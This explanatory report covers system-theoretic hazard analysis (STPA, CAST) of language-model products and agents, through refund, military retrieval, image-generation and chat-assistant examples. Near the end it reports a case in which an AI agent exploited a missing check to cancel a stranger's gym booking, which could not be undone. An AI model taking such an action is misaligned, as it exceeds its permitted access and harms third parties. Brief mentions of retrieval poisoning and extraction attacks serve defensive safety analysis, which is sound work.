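# System-theoretic hazard analysis of language-model deployments and AI agents

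## How system-theoretic hazard analysis works

System-theoretic hazard analysis is a group of safety-engineering methods for working out how a system could cause harm. Engineers developed them for aircraft, spacecraft, power plants and other technology in which software, machinery and people depend on one another. The methods are based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of why accidents happen that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed in the early 2000s. Engineers use one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to find possible accidents in a design or a working system. Investigators use another, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), to study an accident after it happens. Researchers have recently begun to try these methods on products built on language models.

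### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes safety as a control problem. A controller, such as a pilot, a computer program or a government agency, gives commands to a process and receives information about its state. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate. Sometimes the cause is a broken part, but parts that all meet their specifications can also interact dangerously. STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, covers both cases.

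The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe lost during its descent in 1999, is a stock example. The probe had to cut its descent engines the moment it landed, and sensors on its legs signalled touchdown to the onboard computer. In Leveson and Thomas's account, unfolding the legs produced false sensor signals. This behaviour was known, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The computer registered a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. Thomas (2025), in the MIT slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, points out that the legs unfolded as planned, the vibration stayed within design limits, the sensors sent the signal they were supposed to send, and the computer reacted as specified.

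Thomas traces the loss to one unsafe command: the software shut off the engines while the lander was in the air because it had wrongly registered a landing. The software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running unless there was an active landing signal. According to Thomas, the safety assessment missed this gap because it relied on methods for finding failures.

### Step one: losses, hazards and the boundary

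STPA has four steps, which a fictional example can illustrate. An online shop uses a language model to answer customers on its help page and lets it issue refunds. This makes the model an agent, meaning that it plans and calls tools in a loop. A tool call is a request that the model writes in a fixed format, here the words "issue refund" with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

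The first step settles what the analysis should prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, and Leveson and Thomas include damaged reputations and leaked information as well as deaths and injuries. The shop might name two:

- L-1: The shop loses money.
- L-2: A customer loses money that the shop owes.

A hazard is a state of the system that, under worst-case conditions outside it, leads to a loss. Again two will do:

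- H-1: The shop has refunded more on an order than it owes [L-1].
- H-2: A refund that the shop owes is overdue [L-2].

The brackets show which loss each hazard can lead to. Analysts maintain these links throughout the analysis so that they can trace any later finding back to something a stakeholder cares about. H-1 does not always lead to L-1, because a customer may return the money, but the analysis has to assume that the customer keeps it.

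Hazards differ from losses because of the system boundary, which separates what the analysts can design or control from the environment. Leveson and Thomas illustrate why the boundary matters with a nuclear plant, whose engineers cannot control the wind that carries radioactive material towards a city but can control the release. Similarly, the shop cannot control whether a customer is honest, but it can control what its refund tool accepts. The boundary also depends on who does the analysis. The shop cannot retrain the language model, so training falls outside its boundary, whereas the company that built the model would include training and might leave out the shop's payment system.

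Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system must meet. H-1 becomes "the shop must not refund more on an order than it owes". A second kind of constraint applies when the first has been violated. If the shop has refunded too much, it must detect the overpayment and recover it. Neither constraint specifies a technical solution, and Leveson and Thomas advise against specifying one this early because it can hide better ones.

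### Step two: the control structure

The second step is a diagram of who or what commands whom, and what feedback comes back. Authority runs from top to bottom.

The developer, which trained the language model, is at the top of the shop's diagram. It controls the model through training and updates, and receives usage data and complaints as feedback. The shop, which deploys the model, is one level below. It writes the model's standing instructions, sets a ceiling on refunds and can switch off the refund tool, and it receives conversation logs and refund totals as feedback. The model sends commands to the payment system, which returns order records and confirmations. The payment system, at the bottom, moves money to the customer's account. The model is therefore the controlled process in the shop's loop and the controller in the payment loop, just as aircraft automation is controlled by the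 flight crew and controls the brakes.

The customer is harder to place in the diagram because a customer's message can set off a refund, much as a command would. Leveson and Thomas distinguish influence from control. For example, a pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. By that reasoning, the customer's messages enter the diagram as information, not commands. But the diagram only shows who should have authority. A language model processes the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one run of text, and it may not keep the two apart.

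An arrow in a control structure means only that a channel exists. It does not guarantee that the receiver will obey, or that feedback will be timely or accurate. This convention is useful with language models, which often, but not always, follow their instructions. Drawing the arrows can also expose a flaw before any further analysis. For example, if the shop receives only a daily total of refunds, it has the authority to stop a run of mistaken payments but no way to notice one.

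### Step three: unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts identify how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that can lead to a hazard in a given context because it is missing, wrongly given, mistimed, or lasts for the wrong duration. The table shows how these four kinds apply to the "issue refund" command.

| Kind | In the refund example | Hazard |
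|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | UCA-1: The language model does not issue a refund when the shop owes one | H-2 |
| The controller gives the command | UCA-2: The language model issues a refund when the shop has already refunded the order | H-1 |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | UCA-3: The language model issues a refund before the warehouse has confirmed the return | H-1 |
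| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a one-off command | None |

The last row is empty because the fourth kind of unsafe command, one that stops too soon or lasts too long, applies only to commands that have a duration. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with aircraft brakes. A computer that holds the brakes on can release them too soon. When a crew member presses a switch to turn that computer off, the command has no duration, so only its presence and timing can be wrong. The fourth kind would apply if the shop let the language model grant a monthly credit that ran until someone cancelled it.

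One kind can produce several entries. A command that includes a quantity can be unsafe because the quantity is wrong, so a refund of 500 euros on a 50-euro order belongs in the second row beside UCA-2. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds provably complete, but that claim does not cover the contexts, which analysts still have to identify themselves.

The context is the most important part of the wording, because the tool exists to issue refunds and only the circumstances make a refund unsafe. Each entry therefore names the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the command, the context and the hazard. The context has to describe the actual situation. It would be a mistake at this stage to write "The language model issues a refund when it wrongly takes the order to be unpaid", because this mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause and so discourages the search for others.

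Unsafe control actions stay on the list even if existing safeguards might catch them. For example, the shop's accountants might check large refunds every Friday and catch some of the errors. UCA-2 still stays in the table, because STPA is a worst-case method and the check may fail or come too late. It is also undesirable for the language model to pay twice, even if someone might notice.

### Step four: loss scenarios

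A loss scenario explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a correct one would not take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might issue an unsafe control action. The controller may physically fail, its way of making decisions may be flawed, it may receive an unsafe command from another controller, or its process model may be wrong.

A process model is what a controller believes about the thing it controls and its surroundings. Engineers use the word "believes" for brake computers as well as pilots. For a language model, the process model can mean the assumptions implicit in its output, although real incidents have tested how widely this definition applies.

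UCA-2 could occur as follows. A customer returns a kettle and asks for a refund. The language model issues the refund, and the payment system sends the money but takes 40 seconds to confirm it. The software that handles tool calls stops waiting after 30 seconds and reports that it received no response. The text that the language model reads next doesn't show a completed refund, so the process model wrongly has the refund as outstanding. The language model issues the refund again, and the payment system pays again because the order number is valid and the amount is below the ceiling.

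As with the lander, no part has broken. The payment system carried out two valid commands, the tool software kept to its time limit, and a conscientious clerk might also repeat a request that seemed to have been lost. Leveson and Thomas would require the scenario to explain why the confirmation did not arrive, because otherwise there is nothing to repair. Here, the tool software's time limit is shorter than the time the payment system needs.

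Inverting UCA-2 gives a constraint on the controller: the language model must not issue a refund for an order that the shop has already refunded. Adding this constraint to the model's instructions would not help in this scenario, because the model could follow it and still issue a second refund if its information showed no earlier one. The scenario therefore leads to a requirement that the payment system check an order's refund history before it pays and reject a repeat, which works regardless of what the process model contains.

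UCA-2 can also occur when the controller has correct information but gives the unsafe command anyway. Thomas's slides separate these cases from those in which the information was wrong or missing. For example, the order record might show the refund, and the language model might issue another because the customer insists that the money never came. The check in the payment system would prevent this, and a rule that passes disputed refunds to a person might too, but faster confirmations would not. For such cases, Thomas has analysts ask why the controller would make this decision, and look for causes that involve no failure as well as those that do.

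In the remaining scenarios, a hazard occurs without an unsafe command. For example, H-2 occurs when the language model issues a correct refund command on time, but the payment system rejects it because the customer's card has expired, and nobody finds out.

A model evaluation, which tests what a model can do or tends to do but not the organisation and product around it, would probably miss several of these. Testers could put the language model through a thousand simulated conversations and count the refunds it should not have issued. The shop would learn a good deal about how the model responds to insistent customers. However, the testers would find the double payment only if they had simulated a slow payment system, and the expired card has nothing to do with the model.

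### Why failure-based methods fit language models poorly

Older hazard analyses start from a system's components. Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and the effects of each failure. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both suit hardware, which fails at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they are built in by the design and remain until someone changes it (Khlaaf, 2023, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*). Machine learning adds a difficulty, because the design determines how a model learns but not what it will learn. Failure is also hard to define. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a forerunner of the handbook, notes that software can be perfectly reliable and meet every requirement and still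 be unsafe if the requirements are wrong. A language model usually has no full statement of requirements to check it against. In the refund case, an FMEA might well list "confirmation arrives late" but rate it harmless, because the customer gets the money either way. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets fault trees aside for another reason, which is that they assume an identifiable triggering event, and people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without one.

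It is less settled how much STPA adds in practice. Leveson and Thomas, describing their own method, report that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and more. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, call its advantage contested and report a more modest view that STPA may find different causes rather than additional ones, in which case it would complement the older techniques, not replace them.

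### From proposals to worked analyses

Dobbe (2022) made an early call to bring the method to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, which turned seven of Leveson's lessons into advice for AI developers and regulators and described large language models as "unsafe by design". Later that year, Rismani and Shelby (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, reported interviews with 30 machine-learning practitioners, whose first reactions suggested that STPA and FMEA could give risk work some structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Engineers had already used STPA on machines with learning components, and *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed that work. In 2023 Khlaaf named STPA among the techniques needed to analyse emergent behaviour, and Koessler and Schuett encouraged companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence to use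 it, while warning that it takes a lot of time to learn and apply. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied all four steps to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an insulin-dosing algorithm and text-to-image services; they could find only a handful of earlier applications to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) used the method to sort the ways people could lose control of AI systems. Studies became more frequent in 2026. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) addressed agents that call tools, and Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. In July, *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that itself uses a language model to do hazard analysis. The same month, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026),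 a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, still listed as an open question whether STAMP's usefulness carries over to AI.

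## A question-answering system for military planners

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) uses STPA to work out what could go wrong if a language model answered planners' questions about military planning orders. Such a system might save planners time, because a single order can run to more than 100 pages. Schulker, a data scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented the analysis in January 2024 at a workshop on secure AI development run by the US standards agency NIST. The system was a proposal, and Schulker reported no trial of it.

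Developers could already consult plenty of general resources on AI safety, including statements of principle, government toolkits, guides to software testing, and large public collections of language-model tests such as HELM and BIG-bench. It was hard to tell which of these mattered for a particular product, and Schulker hoped that STPA could help developers decide.

### From a long order to a short answer

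The proposed system would search the order for relevant passages and give them to the language model along with the question, so the model would not rely only on what it had learned in training. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually works.

Software first cuts the documents into passages. If these are too long, the main point gets lost, and if they are too short, they don't make sense on their own. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with each question a planner asks.

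The next part, which Schulker calls the retrieval agent, compares the question's vector with the stored ones and returns the few passages whose vectors are closest. It is a search program and, despite its name, does not plan or choose tools. The language model receives the question and the passages and writes an answer. Interfaces carry the question from the planner's computer to the system and the answer back. The planner reads the answer and decides what to do.

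Suppose a planner asks when a fuel convoy has to reach a depot. The main text of the order sets the deadline at 06:00, but an annex moves it to 04:00 and uses a code name for the depot. The embedding model does not connect the code name with the depot, so the retrieval agent returns only the main text. The language model answers 06:00, and the planner schedules the convoy to arrive two hours late.

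Schulker works backwards from this kind of outcome. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. The planner might notice the mistake, but STPA assumes the worst case. The cause could lie in the embedding model, the retrieval of passages or the language model's response. Schulker suggests data curation, automated testing and retraining at a set interval as constraints on these components.

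In the convoy example, curation could mean marking the old deadline as superseded before anyone searches the order. Automated tests could include questions whose answers depend on an annex, and regular retraining could teach the embedding model new code names. As with the double refund, a stricter instruction to the language model would probably not help.

### Seventeen unsafe control actions

Schulker lists 17 unsafe control actions. The table groups them by the part of the system that commits them.

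| Part of the system | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 3 | The vector is wrong, late or missing |
| Retrieval agent | 4 | It overlooks relevant records, returns irrelevant ones, returns them late or returns none |
| Language model | 4 | The response is false, late or missing, or reveals something it should not |
| Interfaces and the system as a whole | 5 | The question does not get in, the answer does not get out, the answer is late or hard to use, or the wrong people have access |
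| Human reader | 1 | Nobody oversees the outputs |

Five of them, in Schulker's wording and numbering, are:

- UCA-4: "Retrieval agent does not provide relevant records when ones exist"
- UCA-8: "LLM provides non-factual response"
- UCA-11: "LLM provides information that it is not intended to share"
- UCA-13: "System provides access to non-authorized individuals"
- UCA-16: "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs"

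The convoy case is an example of UCA-4. UCA-11 and UCA-13 involve a different loss, because even a correct answer does harm if it reaches someone who should not have it.

The list is less precise than a full STPA requires. Leveson and Thomas ask for a context in every entry, and few of these have one. For example, UCA-9 is that the language model responds too late, but what counts as too late depends on whether the operation starts in an hour or a week. Many of the entries also concern data that one component passes to the next, which is not really a command. The list is still useful as a survey of how the system could go wrong, but developers would need to add contexts to turn it into precise requirements.

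UCA-16 extends the analysis beyond the software. The planner is not a reliable safeguard against wrong answers, because checking the convoy's deadline would mean searching the order, which is the work the system was supposed to save. An answer that cited its page would be easier to check, although in this case the cited page would also give 06:00.

Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, reviewed 100 AI incidents and applied CAST to one in which human oversight failed. A health system had used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The model automatically enrolled patients with the highest risk scores and referred a larger group for evaluation. Its developers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need, and it underestimated the needs of Black patients. Doctors could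 also enroll patients, but Walsh and Schulker concluded that the doctors had trusted the model and shown a similar bias. A planner who relies on a question-answering system could make the same mistake, although the model in this incident was not a language model.

### Matching the actions to metrics

Schulker then built a matrix with the 17 unsafe control actions as rows and classes of published metrics as columns. A filled cell means that the metrics are relevant to the action. A test of factual accuracy, for instance, would be relevant to UCA-8 but not to UCA-13. If a row is empty, developers have no published way to measure that danger. A class of metrics with an empty column isn't relevant to any of the actions.

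Schulker concluded from the matrix that some classes of metrics were irrelevant to the losses the system had to prevent. The matrix also showed that the literature on language models offered no help in measuring cyber and information-security risks. However, a filled cell is only a judgement that a metric is relevant. A model could score well on general-knowledge questions and still do badly on military orders full of code names.

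The security finding applies to the literature as of January 2024, and it was slightly too broad even then. Researchers could already use AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions published in 2023, to measure how often an attack made a model comply. But as Mu and colleagues point out, AdvBench has no attacks designed for retrieval systems, so Schulker could not have used it to find out whether the system might leak an order.

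Researchers have since developed measures for this. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses two that fit UCA-11. One is the share of attack queries that extract private information, and the other is the share of the private information that leaks. Both are needed because, even if only one query in 100 succeeds, that query may reveal half the order. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also cites a benchmark for extraction attacks and defences against them.

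Other benchmarks deal with attackers who plant misleading text among the documents, such as a forged annex that changes the convoy's deadline. Mu and colleagues describe two:

- SafeRAG (2025) tests both retrieval and answers against four kinds of attack, including contradictory passages and disguised advertising. It has only 100 test pairs, all in Chinese.
- RSB combines five standard question sets and adds distracting text to make them more realistic. It measures how often attacks succeed, and how often defences miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

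Mu and colleagues also compare 13 attacks on one of the question sets in RSB. Most of them greatly reduced the accuracy of undefended systems, while a defence called TrustRAG kept accuracy stable.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) is a recent addition to these tests. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) called for benchmarks that score security together with robustness to noise and to changes in the data. A planning system would need all three because its orders are long and people keep amending them. UCA-13 is mostly a matter for ordinary tests of log-ins and permissions, which long predate language models.

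Taking a different approach to security, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) argue in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* that people who test generative AI by attacking it tend to focus on the model and neglect the rest of the system and the harm that could result. In their wargame about a drone swarm guarding a military base, the defenders used a security version of STPA to anticipate attacks, and the attackers used a modified version to devise them.

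The attackers came up with 21 attacks. The defenders did not anticipate 11 of these, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one attack, the attackers lured a drone away from the real threat by exploiting the way it automatically investigates anything ambiguous. The drone was working as designed, and the defenders had no countermeasure. These results are a reason to doubt that a single team's list of unsafe control actions is complete, including Schulker's list of 17.

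### Six scenarios for planning tests

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, drew on Schulker's work to help the US Department of Defense plan tests of retrieval systems. They recast their example, a fictional intelligence analyst, as a business analyst who uses a retrieval system to follow competitors and answer questions from senior managers.

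They had found that even experts struggle to write a reasonably complete list of hazards from scratch. Long lists also overwhelm the programme managers and users who must set priorities, so they started with hazards from existing sources, including a federal risk profile for generative AI and a study of real incidents. They placed these hazards in a general model of how people use a retrieval system, using STPA and model-based systems engineering, which describes a system through linked diagrams. In the model, a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts on it, and harm may follow. The model shows where a hazard can arise and which safeguards could stop it from spreading.

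This work produced six "critical hazard scenarios", which Charnetzki and Pomales regard as the most common worst cases. They propose that AI specialists rate the technical risk and that users and mission experts rate the impact. The ratings below apply to the fictional analyst.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Mission impact | Main ways to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | High | Moderate | Simulated attacks, model benchmarks |
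| A user engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate | Simulated attacks |
| The system generates unacceptable content in response to a harmless prompt | Low | Low | Simulated attacks, model benchmarks |
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | High | High | User tests, answer quality, retrieval quality, model benchmarks |
| The user cannot correct output of unacceptable quality | Low | High | User tests |
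| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | User tests |

Each scenario comes with questions to help set the ratings. For undetected errors, these include whether the stored data contradict one another and how users will judge the quality of an answer. A planning system would raise both concerns because annexes can change the main text and planners may not have time to check answers.

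The scenarios also help testers choose methods that suit their level of access. For undetected errors, testers who can see only the finished answers can compare them with answers written by experts. Testers who can examine the components can measure context recall (roughly the share of relevant passages that the search finds), context precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant) and faithfulness (whether the answer follows from the passages). These metrics correspond fairly well to Schulker's entries for overlooked records, irrelevant records and false responses.

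The convoy example shows why one metric would not be enough. The answer of 06:00 would have passed a test of faithfulness because it matched the passage that the language model received, and only a test of recall would have revealed the missing annex. Neither test would show whether a planner was likely to notice the error. Charnetzki and Pomales recommend user tests for that, and they list no other tests for the last two scenarios in the table.

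The Systems Engineering Research Center (2026), which co-sponsored the workshop where Charnetzki presented the work, describes the approach as a way to do "tabletop" analysis before deployment. The approach could save a test team a lot of time, but starting from published hazards left a gap. None of the six scenarios is directly about an answer that comes late or never comes, whereas nine of Schulker's 17 entries are about a late or missing output. A team planning tests for a system that officers use under time pressure would have to add that scenario itself. Charnetzki and Pomales intend teams to adapt the six scenarios to their own programmes, and they planned further pilots, but they reported no results from a system in use.

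## Naming losses and boundaries for a text-to-image service

Schulker's system only answered questions about planning orders, so it was fairly clear what counted as doing that badly. Many AI products have no single job. One example is a text-to-image service, which generates pictures from written prompts and is one of the three cases in *From Silos to Systems*, the 2024 paper by Rismani and colleagues. An artist might use it to sketch a film, a shop to illustrate a leaflet, and a fraudster to fake a photograph.

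General-purpose language models pose the same difficulty as this image service. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that many uses of a general-purpose model are hard or impossible to foresee, whereas developers of a task-specific model know what it is for. The range of possible harms is also wide. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares five classes of AI system and judges only general-purpose chatbots built on language models to be strongly associated with every type of harm it considers.

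Analysts must list losses and set a boundary before they can start STPA. Rismani and colleagues therefore narrowed the case to one use, in which a film-maker generates storyboard images and shows them to a client.

### Six losses

An earlier paper on the same case, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), describes interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated text-to-image models or managed their release. It also describes a workshop with 15 artists from six countries, held in three 90-minute sessions. The researchers did not analyse a particular company's service. They took the steps for preparing training data from public documentation of Google's Parti model.

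The researchers derived six losses from what the artists and developers said they valued: the loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation.

The 2024 paper sorts the losses in its three cases into three classes. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when a system falls short of expectations, or when someone loses money or reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as a loss of privacy. In the storyboard case, the losses of creativity, diversity and accessibility are sociotechnical, and the other three are performance-related. None of the six is safety-critical, whereas the list for the sepsis warning system starts with the death or injury of a baby.

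Other classifications group risks by cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides them into misuse, malfunctions and the systemic effects of widespread use. A fake photograph that ruins someone's reputation could result from misuse or malfunction, but the loss is the same in both cases. A list of losses is therefore a better starting point for STPA, which examines causes later.

The six losses can conflict, and the list does not rank them. For example, "loss of reputation" covers both the artist and the company, but a company that blocks more prompts to protect its reputation may stop an artist from working.

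### Three boundaries

The researchers drew three system boundaries and made a control diagram for each. The losses stayed the same, but the hazards changed with the boundary. The table gives the details from the 2023 paper.

| Boundary | Main controllers | Hazards | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | Responsible-AI team, product team, automated filters | The training data are of low quality, contain harmful content or lack diversity | 22 |
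| Combining the image model with other models | The same two teams, a prompt filter, the image model, an output filter | The image does not match the prompt, there is no image, or the image has adult content | 16 |
| Using the service | Client, film-maker, viewer | The film-maker cannot make a video, the video does not meet the client's requirements, or it spreads false and harmful information | 9 |

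The researchers examined four commands in the first diagram, six in the second and three in the third. They did not try to make any list complete, so the counts do not show which stage is most dangerous.

Some of the findings would be hard to get by testing the image model. For example, a filter that removes non-English text from the training data may also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the service might be unable to draw what artists from those groups ask for. In another case, the responsible-AI team sends its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. The second diagram also revealed that the product team adjusts the image model without feedback on what the output filter catches.

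Rismani and colleagues group the unsafe control actions from their three cases into three types:

- Functional: a controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump does not release enough insulin.
- Poor design decisions or misuse: for example, developers set a filter's threshold badly and harmful prompts get through.
- Communication and coordination: for example, developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or have no time to act on them before a launch.

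These types overlap with the four kinds in the *STPA Handbook*. For example, a requirement that arrives too late is both a mistimed command and a coordination failure. The new types also partly describe causes, which the handbook reserves for step four, and the term "malfunction" could lead analysts back to looking for broken parts. They are mainly useful for reminding analysts that teams are controllers too.

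### Why the model makes a poor boundary

None of the three boundaries encloses the image model alone. A boundary should enclose what developers can control, and they control a model only partly. They choose its architecture and training data, but they do not directly control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns. The 2023 paper adds that such a model is hard to break into components or draw as a control structure.

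The model therefore appears in the diagrams as a single box. This let the researchers analyse the service without knowing the model in detail, but it limited what they could find. They could trace an adult image to a badly set filter, but not to anything inside the model.

The evidence for the findings is modest. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying STPA to each boundary, and none of the researchers was a safety engineer with ten or more years' experience. They compared their findings with published research but did not check them against a live service.

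### PHASE and its pilot

The 2024 paper presents a guideline based on the three cases, called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA and explains them for people with no training in system safety. It includes a list of possible boundaries for an AI system, sample hazards and a worked example. To identify losses, Rismani and colleagues recommend consulting published lists of harms, industry regulations and the affected communities.

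Four graduate students tried an early draft of the PHASE guideline, and the researchers used their feedback to make the wording clearer. The paper does not report which hazards the students found, or whether they found more than they would have without the guideline. The pilot therefore provides some evidence about whether PHASE is readable, but very little about whether it works.

The researchers also acknowledge limits that PHASE inherits from STPA. Describing every relationship as control and feedback makes it hard to represent joint decisions or social influence, and the analysts' values affect the result. A poor analysis could give false reassurance about an unsafe design.

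### Three boundaries for a chat assistant

A general-purpose chat assistant is harder to analyse than the storyboard case because nobody can narrow it to one use. Suppose a local council buys one for its housing staff, who use it to write letters and summarise tenants' files. Some soon also ask it which repairs are urgent. The table shows how the choice of boundary affects what analysts find.

| Boundary | What is inside | A hazard the analysts would find | A hazard they could miss |
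|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Training and the model's answers | The model gives wrong advice about a landlord's duties | Pages are missing from the file that the model receives |
| Product | The model as supplied, its instructions, filters, file search and screen | Pages are missing from the file that the model receives | An urgent repair is refused without anyone reading the tenant's file |
| Deploying organisation | The product as supplied, staff, office rules and complaints | An urgent repair is refused without anyone reading the tenant's file | The same mistake is affecting tenants of many councils |

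Most safety evaluations draw the system boundary around the model. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), they test isolated prompts and responses without considering the interface, the setting or how people use the system. In the council's case, the model could pass a test on housing law and still recommend the wrong repair because the software had cut off part of a long file.

An analysis that draws the boundary around the product would find the missing pages, but not what staff do with the answers. *Safety Nudges* (2026) shows how easily analysts can overlook what is outside a boundary. It lists chatbot risks that people can recognise in a single conversation and deliberately excludes unequal access, job losses and environmental harm. Three people then applied the list to 100 real conversations, and only 4 of the 111 problems they marked fell under "other". This suggests that the list covers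 the problems visible in a transcript, but it isn't evidence about the excluded harms, which the transcripts could not have shown.

Analysts studying the whole organisation would notice that staff had begun to let the assistant set priorities. However, the council cannot retrain the model and sees only its own tenants.

A real case from Australia involved several boundaries at once. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, cite news reports about a man who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking service did not check whether a user was allowed to cancel other people's reservations. It removed the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. He immediately asked the agent to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation.

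Analysts who looked only at the model might attribute this to bad judgement. If they included the surrounding software, they would also ask why the agent could use functions that the gym's normal booking page did not offer. The check was missing from the gym's own system, which was outside both boundaries. Lu and Bengio conclude that the boundary is relative, since a model and its surrounding software can together form one component of a larger system.

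### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

If each organisation analyses only what it controls, some hazards may fall outside every analysis. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is likely because no one in the chain sees the whole system. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them, while deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs and often have less technical skill.

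One answer is to assign each task to whoever is best placed to do it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns tasks to developers and deployers when they have enough information, capability or opportunity to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under the profile, developers should also pass on the information deployers need. This division of tasks is similar to how STPA draws a boundary, because both depend on who can control what.

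The EU's AI Act sets legal boundaries between those who provide a general-purpose model, those who provide a system built on it and those who deploy the system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The article warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act, and that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. California's case against OpenAI is testing how far existing law can hold a company to account for its models and agents.

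Even detailed rules on copyright, a major concern for image services, can leave gaps. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviewed policy and legal documents and found that they spread duties along the chain of companies without consistently specifying what happens if the duties conflict or nobody performs them.

STPA can reveal such a gap if the analysts write constraints for both sides. In the council's case, the developer would have to announce any change to the model in advance, and the council would have to repeat its tests before staff used the new version. Neither constraint is enough alone. Carlucci and colleagues invert a hazard to derive a constraint with a similar dependence, that safeguards must always match the capabilities of the deployed model. A deployer could not meet this constraint without knowing what the model can do.

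### Turning a broad loss into a testable constraint

A critic could object that losses as broad as "loss of creativity" are useless to engineers, because nobody can test whether a service meets the constraint "do not reduce creativity". Khan and Prithula (2026) make a similar complaint about AI risk work in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*. They argue that vague ideas of harm make structured assessment effectively impossible, and propose a detailed taxonomy that also records who suffers a harm, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. Creativity is especially hard to measure. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) starts from the premise that creativity differs between tasks and between stages of the work, so a single score would be hard to defend.

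In STPA, however, constraints come from hazards, not losses, so a loss can stay broad as long as the hazards linked to it are precise. The storyboard analysis only partly achieves this. It links creativity to hazards that testers can easily check, such as "System cannot generate an image". But none of its nine hazards covers a service that matches every prompt while pushing many film-makers towards the same look. The hazard about diversity concerns what the training data represent, not how alike the generated images are. Another hazard refers to "harmful content" without defining it, although Leveson and Thomas warn against words such as "unsafe" that leave the actual condition unstated.

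In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) measure sameness using collective diversity, which they define as the average difference between two pieces of work drawn at random from everything a group produces. They asked people to write short stories and scientific hypotheses, either alone or with the same AI system, and collected 50 pieces for each combination of task and working method. In general, as more people used the AI, average quality rose and collective diversity fell. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the AI's answers.

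Their formula shows how the loss grows. If a share *x* of people use the AI, collective diversity is

(1 − *x*)²*H* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M* + *x*²*A*

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided pieces, *A* the difference between two AI-assisted pieces, and *M* the difference between one of each. Take invented values of 0.60 for *H*, 0.30 for *A* and 0.55 for *M*. Diversity starts at 0.60 and is still 0.588 when a tenth of people use the AI. It falls to 0.50 when half of them do and to 0.30 when everyone does.

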